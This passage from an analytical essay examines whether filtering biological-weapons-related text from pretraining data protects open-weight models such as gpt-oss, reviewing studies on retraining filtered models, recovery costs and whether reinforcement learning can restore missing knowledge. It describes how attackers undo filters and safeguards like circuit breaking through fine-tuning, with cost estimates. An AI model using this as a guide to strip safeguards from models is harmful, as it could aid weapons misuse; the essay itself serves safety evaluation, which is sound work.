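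The models did make the inference, but not when the researchers left out the shared properties that revealed the family tree. With the same amount of text about the creatures, the inference was weaker in larger models. This held for one family of models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and for another at 1 and 7 billion. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model memorises each sentence separately, while a small one has to save capacity by learning the categories. In support of this, they found that larger models memorised the facts faster.

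Sobotka and colleagues also found that models made the inference more strongly after more ordinary pretraining. This might reconcile their results with those for GPT-4, which presumably had more pretraining than GPT-3.5 as well as being larger. If so, a frontier model could be better at such inferences because it was trained on more text, even if its size slightly weakens them. This is a guess, because they tested only small models and measured shifts in probability, not whether a model could state and use what it had inferred.

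The widening gap in the medical experiments also suggests that larger models were not simply inferring what the filter had removed. Rathi and Radford nonetheless think the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that get past the filter, or from a few found with a search tool.

None of these experiments tested a model that, like gpt-oss, reasons at length in writing after heavy RL training. Such a model can write down each hint it recalls and work out what the hints imply together, so the experiments may well underestimate what it could reconstruct. But they provide no evidence for the stronger claim that a good reasoner would recover most of what a filter removes.

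### What developers disclose

OpenAI has named CBRN text as the target of the gpt-oss filter. The public record is vaguer for other open-weight models. Rathi and Radford remark that most leading laboratories filter for safety, citing papers on two open-weight families, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, as well as documents from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They don't say that all of this filtering covers CBRN text, and developers also filter for other reasons, such as to remove toxic language or private information. One of the cited documents is OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, so o4-mini probably had some kind of safety filter, but this doesn't establish whether it had the CBRN filter.

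Anthropic has published more about the effect of a CBRN filter, including scores for a filtered and an unfiltered model with margins of error. But Chen and colleagues describe an experiment and do not say whether any released Claude model was trained on data filtered this way. They give the size of the tested model only as "medium" and do not report what share of the text they removed.

Developers are justified in keeping the list of removed documents secret, because it would show an attacker what to read. That reason doesn't apply to the share of text removed, the filter's recall on a sample of real, human-checked documents, or the scores of a small matched pair of models. Without such figures, a developer's statement that it filtered CBRN text could describe a filter that removed a third of what the model knew, or one like Anthropic's two-step version, which had no measurable effect on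 what the model knew.

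## What returning the documents restores

Filtered models improve when given the kind of text they missed, and in one study they almost completely caught up with unfiltered models. The computation cost less than $100 in the cases that researchers have priced. The amount of ability recovered depends on how much of the missing text the model gets and on whether the test measures text prediction or question answering.

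### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and varied only the data. Any large difference between two models should therefore come from the filter.

The filter has two stages. The first looks for 6,178 terms typical of papers on hazard-related biology. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training text. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Building and running the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

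The main comparison is between a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the list flags, about 8% of the main training text. The weak filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens but uses the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contain much more science. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The strong filter therefore misses very little but also removes a lot of harmless text.

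The table gives percentage scores before any retraining. Guessing would score 25% in the first two columns.

| Model | Hazard-related biology, multiple choice | Hazard-related biology, cloze | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering did no visible harm to general ability. In the cloze test, researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers separately, without showing them together, and count the most probable one as its choice. The filtered models scored close to chance on this test, but on multiple choice they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's 18-point advantage over guessing. They may have known some of the answers or ruled out implausible options. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models were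 simply less used to multiple-choice questions. Extra practice on harmless questions raised the scores of the unfiltered and weakly filtered models by about two points each, so inexperience does not explain the gap.

Based on these scores, the documents add between 8 and 12 points without RL or search (S(1, 0, 0) − S(0, 0, 0) in the earlier notation), which is the loss that retraining had to make up.

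#### Retraining on related papers

To imitate an attacker, the researchers trained the finished models on scientific papers about the subject, chosen by specialists, for a total of about 305 million tokens. The WMDP questions came from the same kind of paper, so the training material was close to the test's sources. O'Brien and colleagues report that every model improved, but that the filtered ones remained "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered baseline.

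The researchers show the final scores only as curves on a plot, without figures for the remaining gap. They also retrained the unfiltered model on the same papers, and its score rose too, so the filtered model can be compared with it before or after retraining. A filtered model could have matched the unfiltered model's starting score and still finished behind it. Recovery cost, as defined earlier, is the cost of matching the unfiltered twin before that retraining, so by this measure the filter may have given less protection than "noticeably worse" suggests.

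Retraining on general encyclopedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, so the improvement came from text on the subject rather than from further training itself. Retraining on the same encyclopedia text undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity whenever the subject comes up. Models protected only by circuit breaking returned to the baseline after a small amount of retraining on the biology papers, while the filtered models stayed below it for more than ten times as long.

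Another experiment in the same study is a reason for some caution about the gains. Hoping to make the filtered models even more ignorant, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers to contain false information, and mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. The false papers often raised the scores instead. Because false information couldn't have taught the models the correct answers, the researchers suspect that the text made them more familiar with biological language, which helped them pick likely options. If so, some of the improvement after retraining on genuine papers may have the same cause. A future study could check this by retraining one copy of a filtered model on real papers and another on falsified ones, and counting only the difference in their scores as restored knowledge.

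The result may also depend on how a model's weights are arranged. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) retested two of the published models and argues that a lack of information does not by itself make a model slow to retrain.

#### The open-book test

For the open-book comparison, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the same collection of papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each one. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory, a non-expert would find hard, and anyone could answer with the abstract at hand.

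When given the abstracts, the filtered models nearly matched the unfiltered one. They had evidently kept the vocabulary and background needed to read a biology abstract, which is expected because the filter leaves most general biology in place. The small remaining gap may mean that the best answers draw on both the passage and the model's memory.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, so the two safeguards complemented each other. But no model, even with both safeguards, withstood retraining followed by an open-book test. So for someone who has the weights and a good set of papers, filtering mostly affects what the model can do without those papers in its context.

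### Models of viral proteins

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Aaron Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Biologists write a protein's chain of amino acids as a string of letters, and these models learn by predicting letters that the researchers have hidden. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data, using four filters of different breadth, and compared the results with unfiltered models of the same size.

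Each model was tested on how well it filled in hidden letters in protein sequences and predicted the effect of a mutation, and on how well its internal activity showed which parts of a folded protein touch. Filtering made the models worse on all three measures for viral proteins, at least at the larger sizes, but had little effect on their results for other proteins.

The loss from filtering grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins. Researchers score predictions of mutation effects by how closely a model's ranking of mutations matches laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered models gained 0.196 on viral proteins and the filtered ones gained only 0.071. On other proteins, the unfiltered models gained 0.232 and the filtered ones 0.231. Larger filtered models evidently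 learned more general biology but could apply only part of it to the viral proteins they had never seen.

At 3 billion parameters, one family of viruses accounted for about three-quarters of the drop in letter-filling performance after filtering. The unfiltered model had also done best on that family. Broader filtering brought diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many sequences made the drop only 1.6 times as large.

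#### Recovery and its cost

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the sequences that the filter had removed. They counted a model as recovered once it matched its unfiltered counterpart, and measured the computation needed in exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). The table shows the computation and its dollar cost for the broadest filter, on the group of viral proteins that took the most computation to recover. The ranges are wide because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. The dollar figures for the four smaller sizes are calculated from the study's price for the largest model.

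| Parameters | Computation to recover (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | less than 0.04 | less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Recovery was nearly complete at every model size. Recovering the ability to predict mutation effects took even less compute, 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs for the largest model, although scores on a few individual tests remained somewhat below the level reached without filtering.

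Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need less text, since they learn more from each example. The larger models did learn faster, but they also had a larger gap to close and needed more text overall. Rathi and Radford found instead that, for medical text, larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training. This could be because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model size the same amount of pretraining data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

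The rising cost is unlikely to prevent someone from restoring a model the size of gpt-oss. The steepest increase in the table is between 150 and 650 million parameters, where the cost rose by a factor of at most 16. If it kept rising at that rate, restoring a model with 117 billion parameters would cost about 1,000 times as much as restoring the 3-billion-parameter model, or roughly $80,000, which is 1% of the $8 million budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed. The extrapolation is crude, because it goes from proteins to text and far beyond the sizes tested, but the estimate would have to be 100 times too low before computation became the obstacle.

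These results are less informative about facts. A protein model fills gaps in a sequence without having to state anything, so it can succeed by learning statistical patterns that many related sequences share, whereas the answer to an exam question may appear in only one paper. The study also used one type of model and trained each version once, for less than a third as long as the original models of that type. Maiwald and colleagues found that the effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so longer training would probably have left more to recover.

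*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's technology-policy centre (CITP), reports that modest retraining also restored some of what a filter had kept out of Evo 2, a genome model.

### The $100 claim

Maiwald and colleagues write that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their retraining took about 17 hours on two chips. Maiwald and colleagues read this as the total for all four runs in the experiment, so one run would take about 10 chip-hours and cost $50 at $5 per chip-hour. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost $170.

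The lower figure is probably right. Pretraining one of the models took 15,632 chip-hours for 550 billion tokens. At the same speed, 305 million tokens would take

15,632 × 305 million / 550 billion ≈ 8.7 chip-hours.

Spending $50 on retraining may not fully reverse the effects of filtering. Maiwald and colleagues write that 305 million tokens recovered the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues say that the filtered models stayed below the baseline. They could both be right if the filtered models reached the unfiltered model's original score but not its score after retraining. Otherwise, the $50 would buy only a partial recovery.

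The estimate also assumes, as Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge, that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model. The first assumption is reasonable for proteins, because most of the sequences are public. For text, O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a good collection would cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is at least 200 times the price of the computation. They based this on the cost of making the WMDP benchmark and its collections of papers, which specialists had designed to be fairly harmless. A collection of dangerous text could be much harder to put together, or an attacker might manage with a rougher one. O'Brien and colleagues note that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection relates to the result.

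Skill is a weaker barrier than access to the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can retrain a model briefly almost certainly has what they need to retrain it for longer. The effort of restoring what was filtered from a language model therefore lies mainly in finding and judging the text. Measuring that effort in chip-hours makes filtering look weaker than it is against a person who lacks the text.

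### Making the subject harder to relearn

A developer might also use the removed documents to make later retraining harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical documents from the pretraining text of models with up to 1 billion parameters. At regular intervals during pretraining, they also trained each model to become worse at predicting a sample of those documents, which they call suppression.

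They then retrained each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives these counts in millions and includes, for comparison, Rathi and Radford's method, which filters individual tokens.

| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
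| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the amount of text needed for recovery by about 20. It hardly changed how well the model predicted general text, but it hurt the model's answers on biology, the subject closest to medicine, somewhat more than document filtering alone did. An unlearning method applied after pretraining increased the text needed for recovery by less than 50% at every model size.

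Undoing the document filter took about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. Undoing suppression took about 20 times as many, which is still only 0.01% of the pretraining text. Glarou and Jaggi describe both budgets as small, and every model they tested recovered.

A short novel's worth of medical text is about 3,000 times less than the 305 million tokens after which the Deep Ignorance models were still behind. Much of the difference probably comes from how recovery was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by relearning their vocabulary and phrasing, well before it knows enough medicine to answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi's results fit this explanation. They kept retraining their two largest suppressed models well after these matched the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers, yet the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than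 models that had only had documents filtered out. Measuring recovery by text prediction may therefore greatly understate how much training text a model needs to recover usable knowledge.

The experiment also shows that the amount of text needed for recovery depends on more than how useful the documents are. The model with suppression and the model with only a document filter had the same gap in their ordinary training text, but the one with suppression needed 20 times as much text to close it. OpenAI has not described using anything like this suppression on gpt-oss. If a developer did, restoring the documents would be harder even though they would be just as useful.

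### Why late reading may teach less

The protein models caught up, but Deep Ignorance reports that its models did not. One difference is how much of the missing material the models got back. Maiwald and colleagues returned the same sequences they had removed, and their retraining ran for up to 0.4% of the length of pretraining, compared with less than 0.06% in Deep Ignorance.

O'Brien and colleagues did not return the documents their filter had removed, either. The strong filter removed about 35 million documents from the main training text, while the retraining collection had about 24,000 papers. Many of the removed documents had little to do with the subject, but even if only one in ten was relevant, the unfiltered model was trained on more than 100 times as many relevant documents as the retraining supplied. Some of the removed documents would have been textbook pages, lecture notes or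 news reports that stated the same facts in simpler words.

Repetition matters because a model rarely learns a rare fact from a single document. Suppose 30 documents mention which wood an organ builder used for his largest pipes. Pretraining on all 30 exposes a model to the fact in many contexts, alongside other facts about wood and pipes. If a model is instead trained later on one paper about the builder, repeated a couple of times, it may learn to continue that paper correctly but still fail to answer a question about the wood. On this explanation, the Deep Ignorance models fell short because they were trained on too little of the relevant text, and an attacker with a larger collection would have got further.

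Training a model on the missing documents late can also make it forget some of what it learned earlier. In the protein study, by the time the 650-million-parameter models had recovered on viral proteins, their prediction error on other proteins had risen slightly, by less than a tenth of the viral gap that retraining had closed. That is a small loss for a narrow subject, though it was larger than any damage the filter itself had done to other proteins. A model like gpt-oss might forget more, because its long RL training came after pretraining and nobody has published how well the effects of that training last when many new documents are added afterward.

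A model may also store a fact in a form it can't use. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, models often failed to recall facts they had stored, and in tests by Balesni and colleagues, models could not combine two newly taught facts without writing out the steps. Facts restored late might therefore stay poorly connected, which would hurt performance most on tasks that require combining them.

The shortfall from late learning may not be permanent. Most of it might disappear with more text, and a reasoning model that writes out its steps could connect facts that the small models in these studies could not. The evidence is thin because the retraining studies measured exam scores or prediction error. None of them tested separately whether a model had stored a restored fact, could recall it and could combine it with others.

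### Models with a removable part

A developer who wants some users to have the missing knowledge can include it during pretraining instead of adding it later. Maiwald and colleagues describe an approach that Cloud and colleagues (2024), Shilov and colleagues (2025) and others have developed, which confines what the model learns about a sensitive subject to a small, known part of its weights. Cloud and colleagues do this by controlling which weights change when the model trains on text about that subject. The developer can then delete that part before general release and keep it for trusted users, which produces two models from one training run.

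*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) includes samples from a small story-writing model with and without its removable part. With the part attached, the model writes about a boy who finds a silver spaceship buried in the ground and climbs in. Without it, the model starts a story about a dancing broomstick and a little robot. The second story is about as fluent as the first, so removing the part seems to have changed what the model writes about more than how well it writes.

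For a hosted model, a removable part could serve vetted users better than the restricted database that O'Brien and colleagues suggest. A database gives the model passages to read, one question at a time, while a removable part stores knowledge that the model learned alongside everything else and can use without being told which passage is relevant. If dangerous and legitimate work in a field both depend on combining many facts, a vetted virologist would notice the difference. The drawback is that the part becomes worth stealing, and a thief who got both it and the rest of the model would not need to retrain anything.

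A developer releasing open weights would publish only the model without the deleted part, and an outsider would have to retrain it to restore the subject, as with a filtered model. The approach then has no obvious advantage over filtering, unless deleting the part also removes knowledge that a filter would have missed.

However, a model with a removable part could make research cheaper. Pretraining a second gpt-oss with the documents left in would take another full training run, whereas this kind of model already includes a close approximation of its unfiltered version. A developer could compare the model with and without that part after any later stage of training.

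### Further training after the text returns

Maiwald and colleagues came closest to such a comparison. They gave filtered, restored and unfiltered versions of their largest model the same supervised fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of mutations. In one version of the experiment, the measurements covered only non-viral proteins, which a developer who filters viral data would still allow. They then tested the models on viral proteins. Higher scores in the table are better, and the two scores for the unfiltered model are calculated from the gaps that the study reports.

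| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.141 | 0.214 |
| Unfiltered | about 0.26 | about 0.31 |

The restored model ended within 0.003 of the unfiltered one.

Before fine-tuning, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was about 0.116. After both had the same fine-tuning, it was still 0.091, so fine-tuning had made up for only about a fifth of the effect of the missing data. The filtered model's score rose by 0.073, or 63% of the original gap, but the unfiltered model improved as well. A developer who looked only at the 63% figure might wrongly conclude that later training had replaced most of the missing data.

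This has the same form as the difference defined at the beginning, S(1, 1, T) − S(0, 1, T), with supervised fine-tuning in place of RL. On these tests, the missing data added more than the later training did, and it still helped after that training. Also training the models on measurements of some viral proteins narrowed the gap to 0.063, and the restored model again matched the unfiltered one.

RL on a reasoning model could give different results from supervised fine-tuning, which gives a model examples with answers, or from experiments on a protein model, which can't reason in writing or look up facts. None of these studies ran RL on both a filtered model and its restored or unfiltered counterpart. O'Brien and colleagues have published matching models that others could use for this, but even the unfiltered ones answer only about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and the models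 may be too weak to gain much from the kind of RL that OpenAI gave gpt-oss.

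## Whether reinforcement learning can supply missing knowledge

Nobody has published that experiment, so the best evidence about what RL could do for a model trained without the filtered documents comes from how RL works and from studies of models that lack knowledge for other reasons.

### How a reward changes the model

In the simplest kind of RL, the model trains on questions with known answers. A program gives each of the model's attempts a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely.

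One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the reward for each attempt at a question with the average for its group. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so before some rescaling the right attempts count for +0.75 each and the wrong ones for −0.25. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so each attempt counts for 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

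Reinforcement learning cannot directly reinforce an answer that the model never writes. A skill learned on other questions can still make that answer more likely, unless the answer is an arbitrary fact.

#### Two museum questions

Suppose a museum gave a teapot a six-digit inventory number and the model has read nothing about it. There are a million equally likely candidates. If the model makes 64 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

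1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.000064,

or about 0.0064%. In a training set with 10,000 such teapots, the model would on average guess 0.64 of the numbers.

Partial knowledge makes a right answer much more likely. If the model has read that the museum keeps its teapots within a block of 1,000 numbers, the chance of a right answer in 64 attempts rises to about 6%. If it can narrow the candidates to 30, the chance is 89%, and RL will usually have a right answer to reward.

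But the program that checks the answers also needs the inventory number, so this kind of RL can only teach arbitrary facts that the training set's builders already had. Training the model on those facts as text would be quicker.

Now suppose the question is which of four villages supplied the clay for the teapot. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so the chance of at least one right answer is 90% in eight attempts and almost 100% in 64. RL can therefore reward right answers from the start, and after enough practice the model's score on the training questions will rise from 25% to 100%. But it will have memorized those answers without learning anything about clay, and it would still be guessing about a teapot that was not in the training set.

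A rise on new multiple-choice questions is better evidence, though the model may only have learned a shortcut such as picking the longest option.

### How much one reward can teach

Information theory measures how much a reward can tell the model. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model's attempt is right with probability p, a right-or-wrong reward carries on average

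H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is never more than one bit, which it reaches when p is one half. A blind guess among four villages earns about 0.8 bits. A blind guess at the inventory number earns about 0.00002 bits, while identifying the number takes about 20.

Text carries far more information than RL rewards do. During pretraining, the model learns the actual next token at every position, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one could in theory carry up to 17 bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts this with RL, where the model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens to gain a single bit. Most tokens are fairly predictable, so the real figure for text is lower. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates it at about 3 bits per token and roughly checks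 this against an assumed size for GPT-4 and its training data. At that rate, a page of 650 tokens carries about 2,000 bits, as much as 2,000 right-or-wrong rewards could carry under ideal conditions.

Some experiments fit this account. LoRA is a training method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that even very small sets of added weights worked as well for RL as training the whole model. The researchers had expected this because RL gives the model so little to store. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which relays their advice, adds that LoRA falls behind full training when a dataset holds more than the added weights can store. RL needed little capacity on the tasks tested, but these results don't rule out that it could store more.

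The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 training runs on a task much like the inventory number, in which a model had to memorise a random value between 1 and N. In theory, the number of examples needed stays about the same as N grows if the model is trained on the value itself, but rises in proportion to N if the model is told only whether its guess is right. The blogger reports that the results matched the theory. This was a single informal test, though its result is unsurprising given the arithmetic.

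Another blog post, *sft v rl* (2025), collects objections from researchers. Rishabh Agarwal argues that a reward for a one-in-a-million success should change the weights more than a reward for a common one. This is correct, since a success that rare carries about 20 bits, but the model needs about a million attempts to get one. Susan Zhang objects that the one-bit limit applies only to a single right-or-wrong score for a whole answer, not to RL in general. This objection matters more, because if the program returned "too high" or "too low", the model could find the inventory number in 20 guesses instead of several hundred thousand.

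This makes it a little surprising that RL works as well as it does, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* tries to explain why. Part of the explanation may be that a good habit takes few bits to select. A pretrained model can already work both carefully and carelessly, and a modest number of rewards may be enough to make careful work more likely, which helps with thousands of problems. A model can't learn 10,000 inventory numbers as efficiently, because it has to learn each one separately.

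### Whether RL goes beyond the base model

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its old ones more reliably. The usual test compares a model after RL with its base model, the same model before RL, and allows both many attempts. The measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128, since

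1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.72.

A base model that rarely solves a problem in one attempt may therefore solve most problems when given 128 attempts. If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, it should greatly raise the success rate for one attempt (pass@1) but barely change the rate for 128 attempts (pass@128).

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found something even less favourable to RL. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within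 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could explain this, since a base model with wrong reasoning might still reach the right number in hundreds of attempts. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems to check. In one set of school-level problems, the base model solved 25 at least once but in less than 5% of attempts, and 24 of those had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The pattern was the same for programming problems, which are hard to solve by luck because the code has to pass a series of tests.

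Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities limit what current RL can achieve. Their choice among six RL algorithms made little difference. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did take a model beyond its base. The information argument predicts this, because the stronger model's solutions are text and can contain methods the weaker model has never used. But the RL runs came from academic and open-source groups and were probably much smaller than OpenAI's, and the researchers leave open whether longer RL would eventually exceed the base model's limit.

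#### A controlled test of exposure

Other researchers have reported large gains from RL on artificial tasks that the base model could hardly do. The two sets of results are hard to compare because nobody knows exactly what the base models were trained on. Charlie Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models, with 100 million parameters, entirely on generated arithmetic word problems. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was also correct.

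In the first experiment, the models trained on problems with 2 to 10 operations and then trained further with RL. When the RL problems were within that range, accuracy improved on a single attempt, but the share of problems solved within 128 attempts did not. When the RL problems were slightly harder, with 11 to 14 operations, the share of harder problems solved within 128 attempts also rose, by up to 42%. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were too far beyond what the models could already do. Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides, because Yue's group mostly tested subjects that the base models knew well, where there was little left to gain.

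The second experiment is closer to the question about filtering. The researchers varied how much of the pretraining data used a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. The pretraining problems in that setting were the simplest ones, with only two operations each. The researchers then used RL to train the models on problems in both settings, with up to 20 operations. When the second setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models' skills did not transfer to it. At 1%, they transferred even to the hardest problems.

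The 1% threshold shouldn't be applied to gpt-oss. One per cent of this small pretraining run is about 100 million tokens, while 1% of trillions of tokens would be tens of billions, and CBRN documents would probably make up far less than 1% of unfiltered text. The small models were also trained only on word problems, so a new setting presumably contained words they had never seen. A model like gpt-oss has been trained on plenty of text about laboratories, even if little of its training text was about weapons. Since each word problem includes all the numbers needed to solve it, the experiment tests whether a skill carries over to a new subject, not whether a model can recover a missing fact.

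Still, the result suggests that the amount of material a filter leaves in the training data matters a great deal. Suppose one model has read documents about teapots and another has not, and both practise on the same open-ended questions, with 64 attempts at each. The percentages are invented.

| Chance of a right answer before RL, filtered model | Chance before RL, unfiltered model | Questions with something to reward, filtered model | Questions with something to reward, unfiltered model |
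|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 0.0001% | 5% | 0.0064% | 96% |

In the first row, RL can reward a right answer to almost every question in both models, so it could close most of the 15-point gap on these questions. In the second row, the gap is only 5 points before RL but could grow to more than 90, because the filtered model produces almost no right answers for RL to reward. In that case, the documents and RL would be complements, and a comparison made before RL would greatly understate what the documents add. On questions outside the training set, RL would close or widen the gap less.

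*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond its base, in this case by using a curriculum of tasks that become harder as the model improves. That fits the word-problem results, but a curriculum helps only where there is a path from easy tasks to hard ones. The inventory numbers of teapots offer no such path, because learning 50 of them does not make the 51st easier to learn.

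#### What the dispute means for risk

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, RL could make a model considerably more dangerous. A novice who gets 128 different answers to a question, one of them right, usually can't tell which one it is. A model that answers correctly on most attempts is far more useful to that person, even if the base model could occasionally have produced the same answer. The limit on what a model can answer at all still matters, because the missing documents could raise it and more RL of the same kind might not.

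Charlie Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of computation between RL and mid-training, another name for continued pretraining, in which their models practiced text prediction on solved problems. On slightly harder problems, using most of the computation for mid-training and the rest for RL gave the best accuracy on a single attempt. On the hardest problems, devoting most of it to RL worked better, but a mixture still beat RL alone by 10.8%. The solved problems taught methods of calculation, not facts, so this is only a rough parallel to restoring documents. But it is some evidence that a worst-case estimate based on RL alone can be too low, even for an attacker who uses no more computation.

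### Reaching facts the model already stores

Models often store facts that they fail to recall, a case the argument has so far left out. Calderon and colleagues, whose test for stored facts appeared earlier, found that when models thought before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not state directly. If RL teaches a model to think in ways that improve recall, its scores on factual questions will rise even if it learns no new facts.

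Medical codes are a useful test because they form a hierarchy. A model asked what a code stands for can guess immediately, or it can recall the code's chapter, then the range within that chapter, and then the code itself. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Renfei Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the same families. Asked directly, DeepSeek's chat model V3 got 54.1% of such questions right and its reasoning model R1 got 77.8%. When the prompt told both models to work through the hierarchy, V3 rose to 71.7%, and the gap shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5. The prompt didn't supply the answers, so V3 must have already stored much of the knowledge it had seemed to lack.

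The researchers acknowledge that the two DeepSeek models differ in more than RL, so they also ran their own experiment. For training, they chose 731 questions from a large trivia set. The model had answered each one wrong three times, and the subject and answer never appeared near each other in a large public collection of text. For testing, they chose 208 other questions that the model also got wrong three times, but whose subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times. The model had probably read these facts but could not recall them. The two sets asked about different kinds of relation, so a model trained on questions about birthplaces, for example, would not be tested on other birthplaces.

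After RL on the first set, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly, or 21 of the 208. After supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, it got two right. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 7.05% with RL and 0.64% with supervised fine-tuning. Since none of the test facts appeared in this training, RL must have improved the models' recall or guessing rather than taught them new facts.

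This evidence has limits. The researchers selected questions that the model had failed three times, so it would get a few right on another try by luck alone. The poor result from supervised fine-tuning suggests that luck explains only a little, though. The public text is also only a stand-in for the model's actual pretraining data. And RL can't learn from questions that the model never gets right, so the model must have answered some of the supposedly unseen questions correctly during training. Either those answers were easy to guess, or they appeared in pretraining data that the public text doesn't include.

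#### What makes RL better at this

Renfei Zhang and colleagues also varied the training method. Training once on a fixed set of the model's own right answers raised the score on the test questions only to 2.4%. When they repeatedly collected fresh answers from the latest version of the model, the score rose to 9.6%, about as good as RL. Penalising wrong answers added little. By contrast, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that RL improved factual recall much more than repeated training on right answers alone. Both studies agree that the model has to practise on its own attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* also found that RL struggled when the base model rarely produced the right answer, as one would expect from the teapot example.

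Reasoning models do not seem to recall what they know as well as they could. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four of them on trivia and found that they reasoned better when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction that would be unnecessary for mathematics. They then used RL on such questions to improve models' recall. gpt-oss had a great deal of RL before release, but mostly on other kinds of task as far as anyone can tell, so it may also have stored some biology knowledge that it had not learned to recall.

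Gekhman and colleagues offer one explanation of these gains. They gave models up to 100 attempts at factual questions, with thinking switched on and off. Thinking raised pass@k throughout, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Thinking therefore lets a model give answers that it would otherwise almost never give, and RL can reinforce an answer once it appears. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers switched thinking off but gave the model the related facts it had mentioned while thinking.

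Recalling related facts may help less on a subject that a filter has removed, because those facts would be missing too. Gekhman and colleagues found that false statements in a model's thinking made a false final answer considerably more likely. A filtered model that tries to recall background on a missing subject may invent it, and more thinking could then make its answer less accurate.

#### Why a higher score does not prove learning

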